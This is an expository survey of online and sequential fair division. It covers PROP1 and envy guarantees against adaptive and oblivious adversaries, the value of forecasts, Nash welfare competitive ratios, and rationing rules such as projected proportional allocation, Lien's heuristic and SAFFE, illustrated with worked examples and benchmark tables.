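The rule that favours the least satisfied recipient fails on a very simple sequence. Suppose there are two recipients, A and B, and 100 items. The first item is worth 1 to both, and A gets it. Each of the other 99 is worth 1 to A and 0.0001 to B. A's single item is always at least 1% of A's total, while B's bundle stays below 1% of B's total because the first item makes up nearly all of that total. The rule therefore gives B all 99 remaining items. A ends with a value of 1, or 2 after adding a missed item. A's half share is 50, so α is 2/50 = 0.04. With m items instead of 100, and later items worth 1/m² to B, α is 4/m.

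This loss comes entirely from choosing greedily. A rule with no knowledge of the future could have given everything to A and still satisfied PROP1, because under PROP1 B can count one item it did not receive, and the first item is worth 99% of B's total. PROP1 is a weak requirement, since it would hold here even though B gets nothing.

The rule that favours the highest relative value fails in the opposite way. If the later items are worth 1 each to A and 0.5 each to B, A gets all of them. B ends with nothing, and even adding the first item would bring B's total to only 1, while half the value B places on all the items is 25.25.

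Defeating the rule based on the PROP1 ratio is harder. When one recipient's ratio is clearly higher, the adversary sends items that only this recipient values. The rule gives them to the other recipient, so the higher ratio falls. Once the two ratios are close, the adversary sends an item worth as much to each recipient as the best item they have missed. Only one can have it, and the lower of the two ratios drops. Repeating these steps slowly drives the ratio towards zero. When Choo and colleagues ran the three sequences for about 500 items, the ratio fell to 0.385 for this rule and to 0.008 for the other two.

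### Losses that every online rule shares

*Closing Gaps in Online Fair Division* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) proves that, for every α above zero, an adaptive adversary can force any online rule, greedy or not, to produce a result below α-PROP1. This remains true if the rule knows the number of items in advance, if all values lie between 0 and 1, and if no item is useful to more than two recipients. Choosing at random doesn't help, and neither does letting recipients add any fixed number of missed items instead of one.

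The proof tracks each recipient's slack. This is the amount by which their bundle, plus the best item they missed, exceeds the value that α-PROP1 requires. The unit of measurement is the best missed item. With two recipients, the adversary has three kinds of move:

1. An item is worth an enormous amount to B and very little to A. If B misses it, it becomes B's new unit, and any surplus B had built up is negligible in that unit. If B gets it, A loses a little slack, so the rule can't keep giving such items to B.
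2. A series of items is worth one unit each to B and increasing amounts to A. If A gets them all, B's slack drops by α/2 each time. If one goes to B, A ends the series with less slack than before.
3. When both slacks are below α/2, an item worth one unit to each breaks the guarantee, whoever gets it.

The adversary must be able to send ever larger items. However well provided for a recipient seems, a later item can be so large that missing it outweighs everything they have received.

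Neoh and Teh rule out a fixed guarantee, but not one that shrinks as the sequence grows. *Online Fair Division* (Du and Sun, 2026) gives a deterministic rule that requires only the number of recipients, n, in advance and achieves PROP1 to within a factor of order 1/log(nm) after m items. For two recipients and a million items, its formula guarantees a factor of only about 0.006, but the greedy rule, which favours the least satisfied recipient, can end at 0.000004. In the worst case, the factor shrinks like 1/m under the greedy rule, but only roughly like 1/log m when the sole obstacle is a lack of information about future items.

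Du and Sun also prove that no deterministic rule can guarantee more than (4n log log m)/log m when m is large enough. This leaves only a small gap in the long run, but the limit does not restrict what a rule could guarantee on sequences of practical length. With two recipients and natural logarithms, it drops below 1 only after about 200 billion items.

Their rule is also myopic, since it bases each decision only on the past and the current item. It tracks how far each recipient has fallen behind 1/(4n) of their total, measured in units of the largest item so far, and assigns each recipient a penalty that grows exponentially with this shortfall. It then gives the current item to the recipient whose penalty would be reduced most by receiving it rather than missing it. This minimises the sum of the penalties, which is called a *potential function*. The rule therefore responds to moderate shortfalls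 in proportion to the value at stake, whereas the failed rules depend only on who is currently last.

### What a forecast of the largest item adds

If the adversary's power comes from presenting ever more valuable items, a forecast of their maximum value should help. Choo and colleagues give their algorithm one number per recipient, the highest value that recipient will place on any item. The forecast doesn't include when that item will arrive, how many items there will be, or their total value. With exact forecasts, the algorithm guarantees 1/n-PROP1 against an adaptive adversary.

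Du and Sun raise the guarantee to 1/2 and Neoh and Teh raise it to 19/30, or about 0.63, for any number of recipients. The 19/30 theorem assumes that the forecasts are exact, that values are non-negative and additive, and that fairness is judged on the final allocation. The rule needs to know the number of items only for a stronger theorem, which adds a limit on envy to the same 19/30 guarantee.

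PROP1 lets each recipient count one extra item, so the forecast allows the rule to include their most valuable item before it arrives. The forecast also provides a fixed unit for measuring slack, so a huge item can no longer cancel a recipient's earlier gains. The rule then assigns each item to minimize a potential function, whose penalty for each recipient rises steeply as that recipient's slack approaches zero.

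The guarantee can be raised if the rule is given a limit κ on how many recipients value any one item. It is then n/(n + κ) whenever this is higher than 19/30. With ten recipients and κ = 2, that is 0.83. Forecast errors reduce the guarantee gradually, provided that forecasts never underestimate the maximum. If the true maximum may be up to 20% below the forecast, the guarantee for ten recipients falls from 0.63 to 0.51. Du and Sun's rule guarantees 1/2 when the forecasts are exact and still achieves order 1/log(nm) when they are arbitrarily wrong.

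Forecasts of the largest item can't remove the loss entirely. Du and Sun construct a case with two recipients and at most 518 items in which no deterministic rule can guarantee more than 1 − 1/33,152, even when given both recipients' maximum item values. The best possible guarantee therefore lies between 0.63 and 0.99997. *Online Fair Division with Additional Information* (Neoh, Peters and Teh, 2025) shows that knowing each recipient's total value for the whole sequence is enough for full PROP1. It uses a greedy rule, so greedy choice can work well when the rule can compare each recipient's current bundle with that total.

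Choo and colleagues also ran their forecast-based rule and the three greedy ones on random data, with eight recipients, 40 items and 500 trials for each of four patterns of values. The forecast-based rule satisfied PROP1 every time. The greedy rules based on satisfaction and on the PROP1 ratio almost always did too, although both can fail in the worst case. But when values were independent and uniform, these two rules produced only 64% and 71% of the greatest possible total utility, compared with 89% for the forecast-based rule. The rule favouring the highest relative value produced 95%, but its average PROP1 ratio was only 0.78.

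### Chance against an oblivious adversary

Forecasts are unnecessary if the adversary is oblivious, meaning that it can't react to random choices. The simplest lottery gives each item to a recipient chosen uniformly at random, regardless of the item's value. Choo and colleagues prove that, in this setting, the lottery achieves α-PROP1 with probability at least 1 − δ, where α is of order 1/log(n/δ). The proof considers each recipient separately. If a single item is worth at least α times the recipient's 1/n share, the condition holds because they either have that item or may add it under PROP1. Otherwise, all the items are small, and a sum of many small random gains is unlikely to fall far below its average.

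The lottery can't do better than this order because each draw ignores the earlier ones. If 100 recipients share 400 identical items, taking turns gives everyone four. Under the lottery, each recipient has a 1.8% chance of getting nothing, and there is about an 85% chance that at least one of them gets nothing.

Cohen, Teh and Wooldridge (2026), in *Online Fair Division under an Oblivious Adversary*, adjust the lottery's odds using past allocations. Their Deficit Allocation rule records how far each recipient has fallen behind an equal division among those who value the items, and gives those with larger deficits a better chance. It keeps separate records for items of different value, so that receiving many low-value items doesn't cancel the loss of a valuable one. The rule improves the guarantee to order 1/log log(n/δ). They also show that, for a wide range of δ, a rule that tracks past allocations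 can't improve on the lottery's logarithmic order if it uses only who values each item and not how much.

In *Randomized Online Fair Division*, Chen and Long (2026) give a rule with a constant-factor guarantee. The rule offers each item to the recipients in a fixed order, and each recipient accepts one of every k items of similar value that reach them, with k depending only on n. For large n, the resulting allocation is at least about 0.38-PROP1 with probability 1 − n⁻ᶜ, for any fixed c. Cohen and colleagues rank their own guarantee above Chen and Long's, but they compare it with a different algorithm and a weaker bound. Deficit Allocation's guarantee is better than the 0.38 guarantee only when the permitted chance of failure is extremely small.

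These rules show that much of the loss against an adaptive adversary comes from the adversary's reactions rather than from simply not knowing the future. The table lists the best guarantees for each kind of knowledge.

| What the rule knows in advance | Adversary | Best PROP1 guarantee known |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | Adaptive | Order 1/log(nm), which shrinks as items arrive |
| Also each recipient's largest item value | Adaptive | 19/30 |
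| Also each recipient's total value | Adaptive | 1 |
| Number of recipients | Oblivious | About 0.38 with high probability, for large n |

Stronger standards still cannot be met reliably, even against an oblivious adversary. One is envy-freeness up to one good, which requires that removing one item from the envied bundle would eliminate any envy. Cohen and colleagues prove that for every online rule there is a fixed sequence on which the rule's chance of achieving any given positive fraction of this standard is exponentially small in n.

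### How to make envy vanish

Envy can also be measured by its size. If T items arrive, each worth at most 1 to anyone, the largest envy could grow in proportion to T. Envy *vanishes* if the largest envy grows more slowly than T, so that envy per item tends to zero.

The obvious greedy rule, which allocates each item to keep the largest current envy as low as possible, can fail badly. Suppose items arrive in batches of three, worth (1, 0.9), (1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1) to A and B. The rule gives the first item to A, because this leaves B with envy of 0.9, whereas giving it to B would leave A with envy of 1. It gives the second to B, which reduces B's envy to 0.8 and leaves A indifferent between the bundles. It also gives the third to B, since this leaves both envies at 0.7, while giving it to A would raise B's envy to 0.9. Every later batch adds another 0.7 to both. After 300 items, each recipient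 envies the other by 70, and both would prefer to swap bundles.

*How to Make Envy Vanish Over Time* (Benadè, Kazachkov and colleagues, 2018) replaces the largest envy with a potential function. Let Eᵢⱼ be i's envy of j without the cut-off at zero, so it is negative if i prefers their own bundle. The potential is the sum of exp(λEᵢⱼ) over all ordered pairs of recipients, for a small positive number λ. Each item goes to the recipient for whom the resulting sum is lowest.

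A comparison with the uniform lottery shows why this works. Under the lottery, an item worth v to i raises Eᵢⱼ by v with probability 1/n, lowers it by v with probability 1/n, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. On average, this multiplies exp(λEᵢⱼ) by at most 1 + 2λ²/n if λ is no greater than 1. Some recipient must do at least as well as the average, and the rule picks the best one. After T items, the potential is therefore at most

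n² × exp(2λ²T/n).

No single term can exceed the whole sum, so taking logarithms gives, for every pair,

Eᵢⱼ ≤ (2 log n)/λ + 2λT/n.

Setting λ to √(n log n/T) makes the right-hand side 4√(T log n/n). With ten recipients, this is about 192 after 10,000 items and 1,919 after a million, so the bound on envy per item falls from 0.019 to 0.002. This version of the argument requires an upper limit on item values and knowing T in advance to set λ.

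In the example with batches of three, a potential with λ = 0.07 gives the whole first batch to A. B's envy then has more weight, and from the second batch onwards B gets the first item and A gets the other two. Each of these later batches increases both recipients' preference for their own bundle by 0.7.

The remaining growth in envy comes from not knowing the future. Goldberg and colleagues report that Benadè and his co-authors prove that an adaptive adversary can force envy of order Tʳᐟ² for every r below 1, even with two recipients, so no rule can guarantee envy that grows much more slowly than √T. Greedy choices account for the difference between growth like √T and growth in proportion to T.

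The uniform lottery achieves almost the same envy bound, but it gives many items to people who don't value them. If only two of 100 recipients value each item, this happens to 98% of the items on average. Neoh and Teh compare it with the Like rule, which holds the lottery only among those who value the item. The Like rule multiplies the PROP1 guarantee by about n/κ, with the guarantee capped at 1, where κ is again the largest number of recipients who value the same item. But it can increase envy, because fewer people are in the lottery for each item and luck has a larger effect on the differences between them.

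### Envy and discrepancy

With two recipients, giving A an item worth a to A and b to B changes their envies by (−a, b), and giving it to B changes them by (a, −b). Choosing who gets each item so that the running sum of these changes stays close to zero is a problem in *discrepancy theory*, which studies how evenly a collection of vectors can be split. With n > 2 recipients, the equivalent problem is to sort the vectors into n groups whose sums stay close together.

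*Online Envy Minimization and Multicolor Discrepancy* (Halpern, Psomas and colleagues, 2025) uses this link to prove that the lowest achievable envy and discrepancy against an oblivious adversary both grow as √log T. Ignoring constants, this is about 4 after a million items, compared with 1,000 for √T, so an adversary who can't react to random choices is again much less harmful.

Even a decision-maker who knows the whole future can face a hard computational problem. Goldberg and colleagues prove this for cumulative maximum envy, their measure of envy throughout the sequence. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a constant factor of the minimum, even if all recipients have the same valuations. The task becomes easier if the decision-maker can also choose the order of the items. With two recipients who have the same valuations, a simple greedy algorithm then comes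 within a factor of 3/2 of the minimum.

### Nash welfare when items can be divided

For divisible items, researchers usually compare the geometric mean of final utilities with the best a planner could have achieved in hindsight. The worst-case ratio between the two is the *competitive ratio*, so a ratio of 1 is perfect. Banerjee, Gkatzelis and colleagues show in *Online Nash Social Welfare Maximization with Predictions* that without forecasts no rule can do better than a ratio of order min{n, T}. Splitting every item equally already achieves a ratio of n.

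In one example, n items arrive in sequence for n people. The first item is worth 1 to everyone, and the person who gets the smallest share of it, at most 1/n, has no use for later items and drops out. The second item is worth far more than the first to everyone else, and the person with the smallest share of it, at most 1/(n − 1), drops out next. This continues until one person is left. A planner who knew the order would give each item to the person about to drop out. Every online rule has to divide the items without this information, so its geometric mean is lower than the planner's by a factor of nearly (1 × 2 × … × n)^(1/n), which is 38 for 100 people.

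Now suppose the rule is given each person's total value for all the items, and every total is 1. Banerjee and colleagues prove that greedy Nash allocation still has a ratio of order n, because it gives extremely high priority to people who have nothing. Suppose item t is worth nearly 1 to person t, nothing to those who have had their turn, and a tiny amount to those still waiting. The tiny amounts grow quickly from one item to the next but stay tiny. The greedy rule maximises a product in which those still waiting have almost nothing, so it divides each item almost equally between them and person t. Person 1 gets about 1/n of the one item they care about, and person 2 gets about 1/(n − 1). With 100 recipients, the loss is again a factor of about 38, but this time the greedy rule causes it.

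Their *Set-Aside Greedy* algorithm prevents this. It splits half of every item equally, which guarantees each person 1/(2n) of their total value by the end. It allocates the other half greedily, but counts the guaranteed amount as if each person already had it. Everyone then appears to have something, so tiny benefits no longer get priority. In the example, each person gets the whole greedy half of the item they care about, so the loss is at most a factor of about 2.

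With exact forecasts, the competitive ratio is at most log(2n), or 5.3 for 100 recipients. If the forecasts underestimate everyone's total by a factor of ten, the bound rises only to 7.6, but if they overestimate everyone's total by a factor of two, it doubles to 10.6. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, even with exact totals, no online rule can achieve a ratio of order (log n)ᶜ for any c below 1. So the best ratio for a rule that knows the totals but not the rest of the future is roughly log n, while a purely greedy rule's ratio can be of order n.

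### Greedy Nash allocation for other aims

A rule designed for Nash welfare turns out to serve other aims as well. *The Long Arm of Nashian Allocation in Online p-Mean Welfare Maximization* covers all measures of the form

((U₁ᵖ + U₂ᵖ + … + Uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p),

where p is at most 1. This is the α-fairness family again, with p = 1 − α, so Nash welfare corresponds to p = 0 and max-min fairness to the limit as p falls to −∞. The theorems assume that each recipient's total value for all items is 1. A weaker assumption also works, in which the rule knows the totals and they differ by no more than a constant factor.

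The main result is a bound on how much better any other allocation could be. Give everyone a starting utility of 1/n, which an equal split of part of each item can supply. Treat items as arriving in very small pieces, and give each piece to the recipient with the highest value of v/U, where v is the value of the piece and U is the recipient's utility so far. Each piece raises the sum of log U by this highest value. Under another allocation, the piece might go to someone else. Their gain, divided by the utility they end up with under the greedy rule, can't exceed the same highest value. Adding this up over all pieces, and writing Vᵢ for recipient i's utility under the other allocation, gives

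V₁/U₁ + V₂/U₂ + … + Vₙ/Uₙ ≤ n log(n + 1).

The sum of log U can rise by at most the right-hand side, because each U starts at 1/n and never exceeds 1 + 1/n. So no other allocation can multiply recipients' utilities by more than log(n + 1) on average. Few people can therefore be very badly off under the greedy rule if another allocation would have served them well.

Adding the equal split is enough to give a competitive ratio of order log n for Nash welfare and measures close to it. The same rule achieves a ratio of about n^(|p|/(|p|+1)) for negative values of p down to −1. Below −1, where the worst-off matter even more, the rule must also reserve part of each item for the people whose current utility plus a scaled-down value of the items still to come is lowest. Counting future items keeps the rule from helping people who have little now but will do well later. The ratio is then about √n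 for every p below −1 and for max-min fairness. Matching lower bounds show that no rule could do much better.

An example by Banerjee and colleagues shows why max-min fairness is much harder. Suppose 100 people form ten groups of ten. Each group gets an item worth ½ to each of its members. Then nine members of each group each get an item worth ½ to them and nothing to anyone else. The tenth members, one from each group, share one last item worth ½ to each of them. When a group's first item arrives, nobody can tell who the tenth member will be, so an online rule can do no better than split it equally. The tenth members end with 0.1 each. A planner who knew the sequence in advance would give them most of their group's first item and leave everyone with about 0.5. This is a larger version of the two-item example, in which the right choice depended on who would have another chance.

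### Cumulative fairness against a fixed allocation

Si Salem and colleagues compare an online policy with a less demanding benchmark, the best single allocation in hindsight, used in every round. Under the online policy, the decision-maker must choose each round's allocation before learning that round's utilities. The policy's *regret* is its shortfall in cumulative fairness relative to the benchmark. If regret tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, the policy eventually does as well as the best fixed allocation.

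They prove that no policy can achieve this against an unrestricted adversary. A small example shows why for Nash welfare. In each round of the first half, the decision-maker splits one unit between two recipients. In the second half, one recipient gets 1 per round whatever the decision-maker does, and the other gets nothing. If the first recipient will get the later units, the best fixed allocation gives every earlier unit to the second, so that both average 0.5 and the product is 0.25. If the second will get them, it is best to give every earlier unit to the first. A decision-maker who doesn't know which case applies can do no better than split the units equally, which gives averages of 0.75 and 0.25 and a product of about 0.19. The ratio of the two products stays the same however long the sequence is, so the regret never vanishes.

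This loss comes from not knowing future conditions, and it disappears if there is a limit on how much they can change. Si Salem and colleagues propose two limits, either of which is enough to avoid the loss. The first restricts how far, in total, the best fixed allocation's utilities can stray from their average over the whole period. The second allows large swings as long as they nearly cancel out within blocks of rounds that are short compared with the whole period, as they would with a daily cycle of demand. The example violates both limits because the imbalance lasts for half the sequence.

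Under these conditions, their policy keeps a weight for each recipient and updates it as utilities come in, giving more weight to those who have done badly. After each round, it adjusts the allocation slightly in the direction that would have raised the weighted sum of utilities. The regret is at most of order 1/√T plus a term that measures how much conditions vary. The policy requires no forecast or information about the pattern of variation.

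Si Salem and colleagues tested the policy in simulated networks of caches, which store copies of popular files close to the users who request them. Storage is limited, so the choice of files determines which users can get theirs from nearby. When request patterns changed over time, the policy came close to the cumulative benchmark, while an online policy designed for fairness in each round did not. The simulated changes in demand were of a kind the theorem covers, so the tests don't show how the policy would perform under a lasting shift like the one in the example.

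## Stochastic models of a limited stock shared among later arrivals

Worst-case rules are designed for any possible sequence of arrivals, but many organisations have some idea of what demand to expect. A food bank whose truck visits the same sites every month has records of how many people usually come to each one, even if it can't predict exactly how many will come tomorrow.

In the standard model, a decision-maker has one stock of size s and visits n recipients in a fixed order. The decision-maker knows the probabilities of future demands but learns recipient i's actual demand dᵢ only on reaching them, then gives them an amount xᵢ and moves on. The *fill rate* xᵢ/dᵢ is the share of the recipient's demand that is met, and it counts as 1 if the demand is zero.

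Each recipient appears only once, so unfairness cannot be corrected in a later round and can only be prevented by holding back stock for later arrivals. Both kinds of myopic rule amount to first come, first served, because when only one recipient is present, the fairest choice for the moment is to meet that recipient's demand in full.

Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, measure fairness in two ways. The *expected lowest fill rate* is the lowest fill rate in each run, averaged over runs. The *lowest expected fill rate* is the lowest of the recipients' average fill rates over runs. The second measure is never lower than the first, and it can be high even if every run leaves somebody badly off, as in the earlier coin-toss example.

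### Working backwards from the last recipient

Dynamic programming finds the rule with the highest expected lowest fill rate by solving the last decision first and then working backwards. Hojny, Spieksma and Wessel, in *Evaluating Fairness of Sequential Resource Allocation Policies*, describe the version that Lien, Iravani and Smilowitz published in 2014, in work on supplying food banks in Chicago. Let Vᵢ(s, f, d) be the best achievable expected result when recipient i wants d, the stock left is s, and the lowest fill rate so far is f. Then

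Vᵢ(s, f, d) = max over x of E[Vᵢ₊₁(s − x, min{f, x/d}, D)],

where D is the next recipient's random demand. For the last recipient, the value is min{f, s/d}. The calculation has to keep track of f because a fill rate of 90% does nothing for the minimum if somebody has already received only 50%.

Suppose the stock is 12. Recipient A wants 8, B wants 4, and C wants 4 with probability ¾ and otherwise nothing. First come, first served gives A 8 and B 4, which leaves nothing for C. The lowest fill rate is 0 if C wants 4 and 1 if not, so its expected value is 0.25.

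The best plan can be found by working backward from C, who should get whatever is left, up to 4. If A has already received 8, the best amount for B is 2, which leaves 2 for C and gives an expected lowest fill rate of 0.5. If A received only 6, B and C can have 3 each. Everyone then has a fill rate of 0.75, and no other amount for A does better.

When C wants nothing, the plan leaves 3 units unused even though A and B each went short by a quarter. Serving A and B in full would be better if the probability that C wants anything were below ¼.

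The calculation soon becomes very large. Hojny and colleagues needed about two hours on 24 processor threads and more than 100 GB of memory for a single case with 21 recipients, even though they assumed demands were independent. If demands are correlated, the programme also has to track every earlier demand, because each one helps predict later ones.

### Two simpler rules

Lien and his co-authors proposed a heuristic that looks only one recipient ahead. It has three steps:

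1. Set aside part of the stock for the current recipient and the next one, in proportion to their share of the average demand of everyone not yet served.
2. Split this part between the two, using the current recipient's actual demand and the next one's median demand. If the two medians differ, adjust for how variable the next demand is.
3. Reduce the amount if it would give the current recipient a higher fill rate than the lowest so far.

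The last recipient gets whatever is left, up to their demand. In the example, the average demands are 8, 4 and 3, so the first step sets aside 12/15 of the stock for A and B, or 9.6 units. A gets two thirds of that, or 6.4 units. The remaining 5.6 units are for B and C, whose median demands are both 4, so B gets 2.8 units, which leaves up to 2.8 for C. The expected lowest fill rate is 0.70.

The rule by Manshadi and colleagues, *projected proportional allocation*, looks at all the remaining recipients but uses only their average total demand, given everything observed so far. If that average is m, the current recipient gets

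x = s × d/(d + m), or d if that is less.

A therefore gets 12 × 8/15 = 6.4, B gets 5.6 × 4/7 = 3.2, and 2.4 units remain for C.

| Rule | A | B | C, if C wants 4 | Expected lowest fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lien's heuristic | 6.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.70 |
| Projected proportional allocation | 6.4 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 0.65 |
| Dynamic programme | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

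Projected proportional allocation does slightly worse than Lien's heuristic here because it reserves stock for C's average demand of 3, although C never wants 3. But it needs very little information. It doesn't require the full demand distribution, or even the order in which the later recipients will come.

### What projected proportional allocation guarantees

Let μ be the expected total demand divided by the stock. If demand were certain, the best possible fill rate for everyone would be 1 when μ is at most 1, and 1/μ otherwise. Manshadi and colleagues prove that, for μ up to 1 + 1/n, the expected lowest fill rate under their rule is at least

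1 − nμ/(2(n + 1)).

For larger μ, it is at least (n + 1)/(2n) of the 1/μ possible if demand were certain. With four recipients and μ = 1, the guarantee is 0.6, and it approaches one half as n grows.

The proof works backwards from the last recipient and tracks the ratio of expected remaining demand to remaining stock. When the rule rations someone, the handover leaves this ratio unchanged, so it changes only when there is news about demand. The proof then bounds the harm from that news.

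No rule can guarantee more. For scarce stock, this can be shown with an example. Suppose each recipient who wants anything wants the same amount D, but demand stops after k recipients, where k is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n. A rule has no information about whether the current recipient is the last, so it must fix in advance the amounts y₁, y₂, …, yₙ to hand out for as long as demand continues, and these can't add up to more than s. If demand stops after k recipients, the lowest fill rate is at most yₖ/D. The average of the lowest fill rate over all k is therefore at most s/(nD), which equals (n + 1)/(2n) times 1/μ.

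With hindsight, the decision-maker could split the stock equally among the k recipients. If D is at least as large as the stock, this multiplies the average by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which is about 5.2 for 100 recipients. But first come, first served also reaches s/(nD) in this case, so the whole loss comes from not knowing when demand will stop. Being myopic gives worse results in other cases. If two recipients are both certain to want the whole stock, first come, first served leaves the second with nothing, while projected proportional allocation gives each half.

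The rule also has the best possible guarantee for the lowest expected fill rate. This guarantee is 1 − μ/4 when μ is at most 1, so it is 0.75 when expected demand equals the stock, however many recipients there are. Manshadi and colleagues considered a variant that, like Lien's heuristic, never gives anyone a higher fill rate than the lowest so far. The variant has the same guarantee as the original rule for the expected lowest fill rate, but it systematically disadvantages later arrivals.

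They tested their rule on simulated epidemics based on models used to forecast COVID-19. An infection spreads along a line of four places, and each place's need for medical supplies is proportional to its peak number of infections. In 1,000 simulations with a stock equal to the average total demand, the expected lowest fill rate was 0.782 under projected proportional allocation, 0.785 under the dynamic programme and 0.831 for a planner with hindsight. They also tried committing to one fill rate for every place until the stock ran out. The best such rate was 100%, which is first come, first served, and it gave an expected lowest fill rate of 0.544.

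The size of this advantage depends on how demands are related. An early outbreak in one place predicted demand in the others, which favours a rule that updates its forecast. When total demand varies little, a fixed target can have a better guarantee than projected proportional allocation. For μ = 1, this happens when the standard deviation of total demand is below about 30% of its mean. In the epidemic simulations, the standard deviation was 66% of the mean.

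### Fixing the amounts in advance

Hojny and colleagues propose fixing each recipient's amount before the first visit. They find the amounts with a linear programme that maximises the lowest fill rate, averaged over all possible combinations of demands, with the total amount limited by the stock. For each combination, the programme has a variable for the lowest fill rate, which can't exceed any recipient's amount divided by their demand. Recipients with the same demand distribution get the same amount, wherever they come in the order. Hojny and colleagues also test an adaptive version that solves the programme again at each visit.

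In the example with A, B and C, the fixed plan is as good as the dynamic programme because only the last demand is uncertain, so nothing learned earlier could improve the plan. In general, however, a fixed plan does not use helpful information that arrives along the way. Hojny and colleagues compared the rules in 1,800 settings with between 14 and 21 recipients, running each setting 250 times. The table shows the results for 14 recipients. "Scarce" means that the stock was half or three quarters of the expected demand.

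| Rule | Expected lowest fill rate, scarce | Lowest expected fill rate, scarce | Expected lowest fill rate, stock equal to expected demand | Lowest expected fill rate, stock equal to expected demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programme | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Dynamic programme that ignores past fill rates | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Lien's heuristic | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
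| Projected proportional allocation | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Fixed amounts | 0.24 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Fixed amounts, recalculated at each visit | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The comparison doesn't include first come, first served, but we can estimate its expected lowest fill rate. The lowest fill rate is 1 if the stock covers all demand and usually close to 0 if it doesn't, so the expected value is roughly the probability that the stock is sufficient. When the stock equals expected demand, this probability is a little over one half for the skewed distributions in the study. First come, first served would then do clearly worse than projected proportional allocation but probably better than the fixed amounts. When the stock is only half the expected demand, first come, first served would rarely leave anything for the last recipient.

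The fixed plan's results differ so much between the two measures because it gives the same amount whether demand is high or low. Most recipients get a large share of what they want on average, but among 14 of them, somebody nearly always has an unusually high demand and gets a small fraction of it. Under Lien's heuristic, the two measures are almost equal, which suggests that the same recipient comes out worst nearly every time. This happens because the heuristic limits later fill rates, so one low fill rate reduces those of almost everyone who comes afterwards. The heuristic also does worse with more recipients. When stock equals expected demand, its expected lowest fill rate falls from 0.70 for 14 recipients to 0.64 for 21, while the dynamic programme's stays at 0.81.

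A similar result holds when the recipients stay the same and the resources arrive one by one from a known distribution. Balseiro and Xia's *Uniformly Bounded Regret in Dynamic Fair Allocation* shows that, under max-min fairness, a plan based only on averages can fall short of the best allocation in hindsight by order √T over T arrivals. If the decision-maker revises the plan, at most on the order of log log T times, the shortfall stays below a constant however long the sequence is. For Nash welfare and other smooth measures, the shortfall is bounded even without revision.

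### Recipients who come back

Hassanzadeh, Kreačić and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Fair Resource Allocation under a Markov Decision Process Framework*, allow recipients to make several requests and aim for high Nash welfare in the final totals. Their rule, SAFFE, has three steps in each round:

1. For each recipient, add the average of all their future requests to their current one.
2. Plan how to divide the remaining stock so that final totals, including past allocations, are as equal as possible. Nobody's planned amount can exceed the sum from step 1.
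3. Hand over only the part of each planned amount that belongs to the current request. Someone who asks for 4 now, will ask for 6 later on average, and has a planned amount of 5 gets 2 now.

SAFFE tends to reserve too much because it treats average future demand as certain. A variant, SAFFE-D, subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each expected future request. The multiple shrinks towards the end of the period, as less uncertainty remains.

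Suppose the stock is 10 and A asks for 10 now. B will ask for either 2 or 8 in the next round, with equal probability. A greedy rule gives A everything, so B gets nothing and the Nash welfare is zero. B's average request is 5, so SAFFE gives A 5 now. B then gets 2 or 5, and 3 units go unused if B asks for 2. The standard deviation of B's request is 3. If SAFFE-D subtracts two thirds of this from the average, it reserves 3 for B and gives A 7. The product of A's and B's totals is 10 or 25 under SAFFE and 14 or 21 under SAFFE-D. Averaging the logarithms of these products, as Hassanzadeh and colleagues do, is equivalent to a guaranteed product of 15.8 under SAFFE and 17.1 under SAFFE-D. Giving A two thirds of the stock achieves the highest possible value, 17.2.

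Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested the rules on sales records from ten shops that draw on a shared warehouse every week, with enough stock for half the expected demand. When every shop asked every day, SAFFE-D matched the plan made with hindsight. When they deleted half the requests at random, SAFFE-D's geometric mean of utilities was 0.8% below the hindsight plan's, compared with 4% for SAFFE and 8% for HOPE-Online, an earlier rule designed for recipients who ask only once. These results are stronger evidence for SAFFE-D than its theoretical guarantee, which only keeps the gap from the hindsight plan within a bound that grows like T^(3/2). Total demand grows like T, so the guarantee is uninformative over long periods.

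### Envy and leftover stock

A decision-maker who has been too cautious can give the last recipient all the remaining stock, up to that recipient's demand, without lowering the minimum fill rate. But this doesn't work if the goal is to limit envy, because earlier recipients would prefer the last one's share.

Sinclair, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential Fair Allocation*, study this problem for a truck with stock B that visits T sites. A random number of people come to each site, and everyone wants as much as they can get. With hindsight, the fair solution is to give each of the N people B/N, which causes no envy and leaves nothing over. The paper measures how far a rule departs from this in three ways: the largest difference between what someone gets and B/N, the largest envy between any two people, and the leftover stock. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it proves two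 limits:

- No rule can keep everyone's amount closer to B/N than about 1/√T.
- A rule that keeps this difference, or envy, below L must risk leaving at least about min{√T, 1/L} units unused.

The first limit holds because the total number of people typically varies by about √T. This makes B/N uncertain by about 1/√T, and the truck has to serve the first site before anyone knows the total.

The second limit comes from the end of the route. Suppose k sites remain. The number of people still to come is uncertain by about √k, so the truck must carry about √k spare units to avoid leaving the last people short. If fewer people come than expected, the rule can use up the surplus only by giving each person more. The limit on envy allows at most L extra per person, so the roughly k people left use up only about kL units. The leftover is about √k − kL, which is largest when k = 1/(4L²) and then equals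 1/(4L). If L is so small that this k exceeds the number of sites T, the leftover is of order √T instead.

With 10,000 sites, allowing differences of about 0.01 units per person risks about 100 leftover units, while allowing 0.1 reduces this to about 10. With about one person per site and one unit per person, 100 units are only about 1% of the stock. On long routes, both envy and the leftover share can therefore be small, but reducing either beyond a certain point increases the other.

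The paper's algorithm, Guarded-Hope, achieves the best possible trade-off up to constants and logarithmic factors. It works as follows:

1. Calculate a lower amount per person by dividing the stock by a high estimate of the total number of people. Add roughly L to get an upper amount.
2. At each site, check whether the remaining stock could cover the upper amount for everyone present and the lower amount for a high estimate of everyone still to come. If so, give everyone present the upper amount, and otherwise the lower one.
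3. If the stock can't cover even the lower amount for those present, split what is left equally among them.

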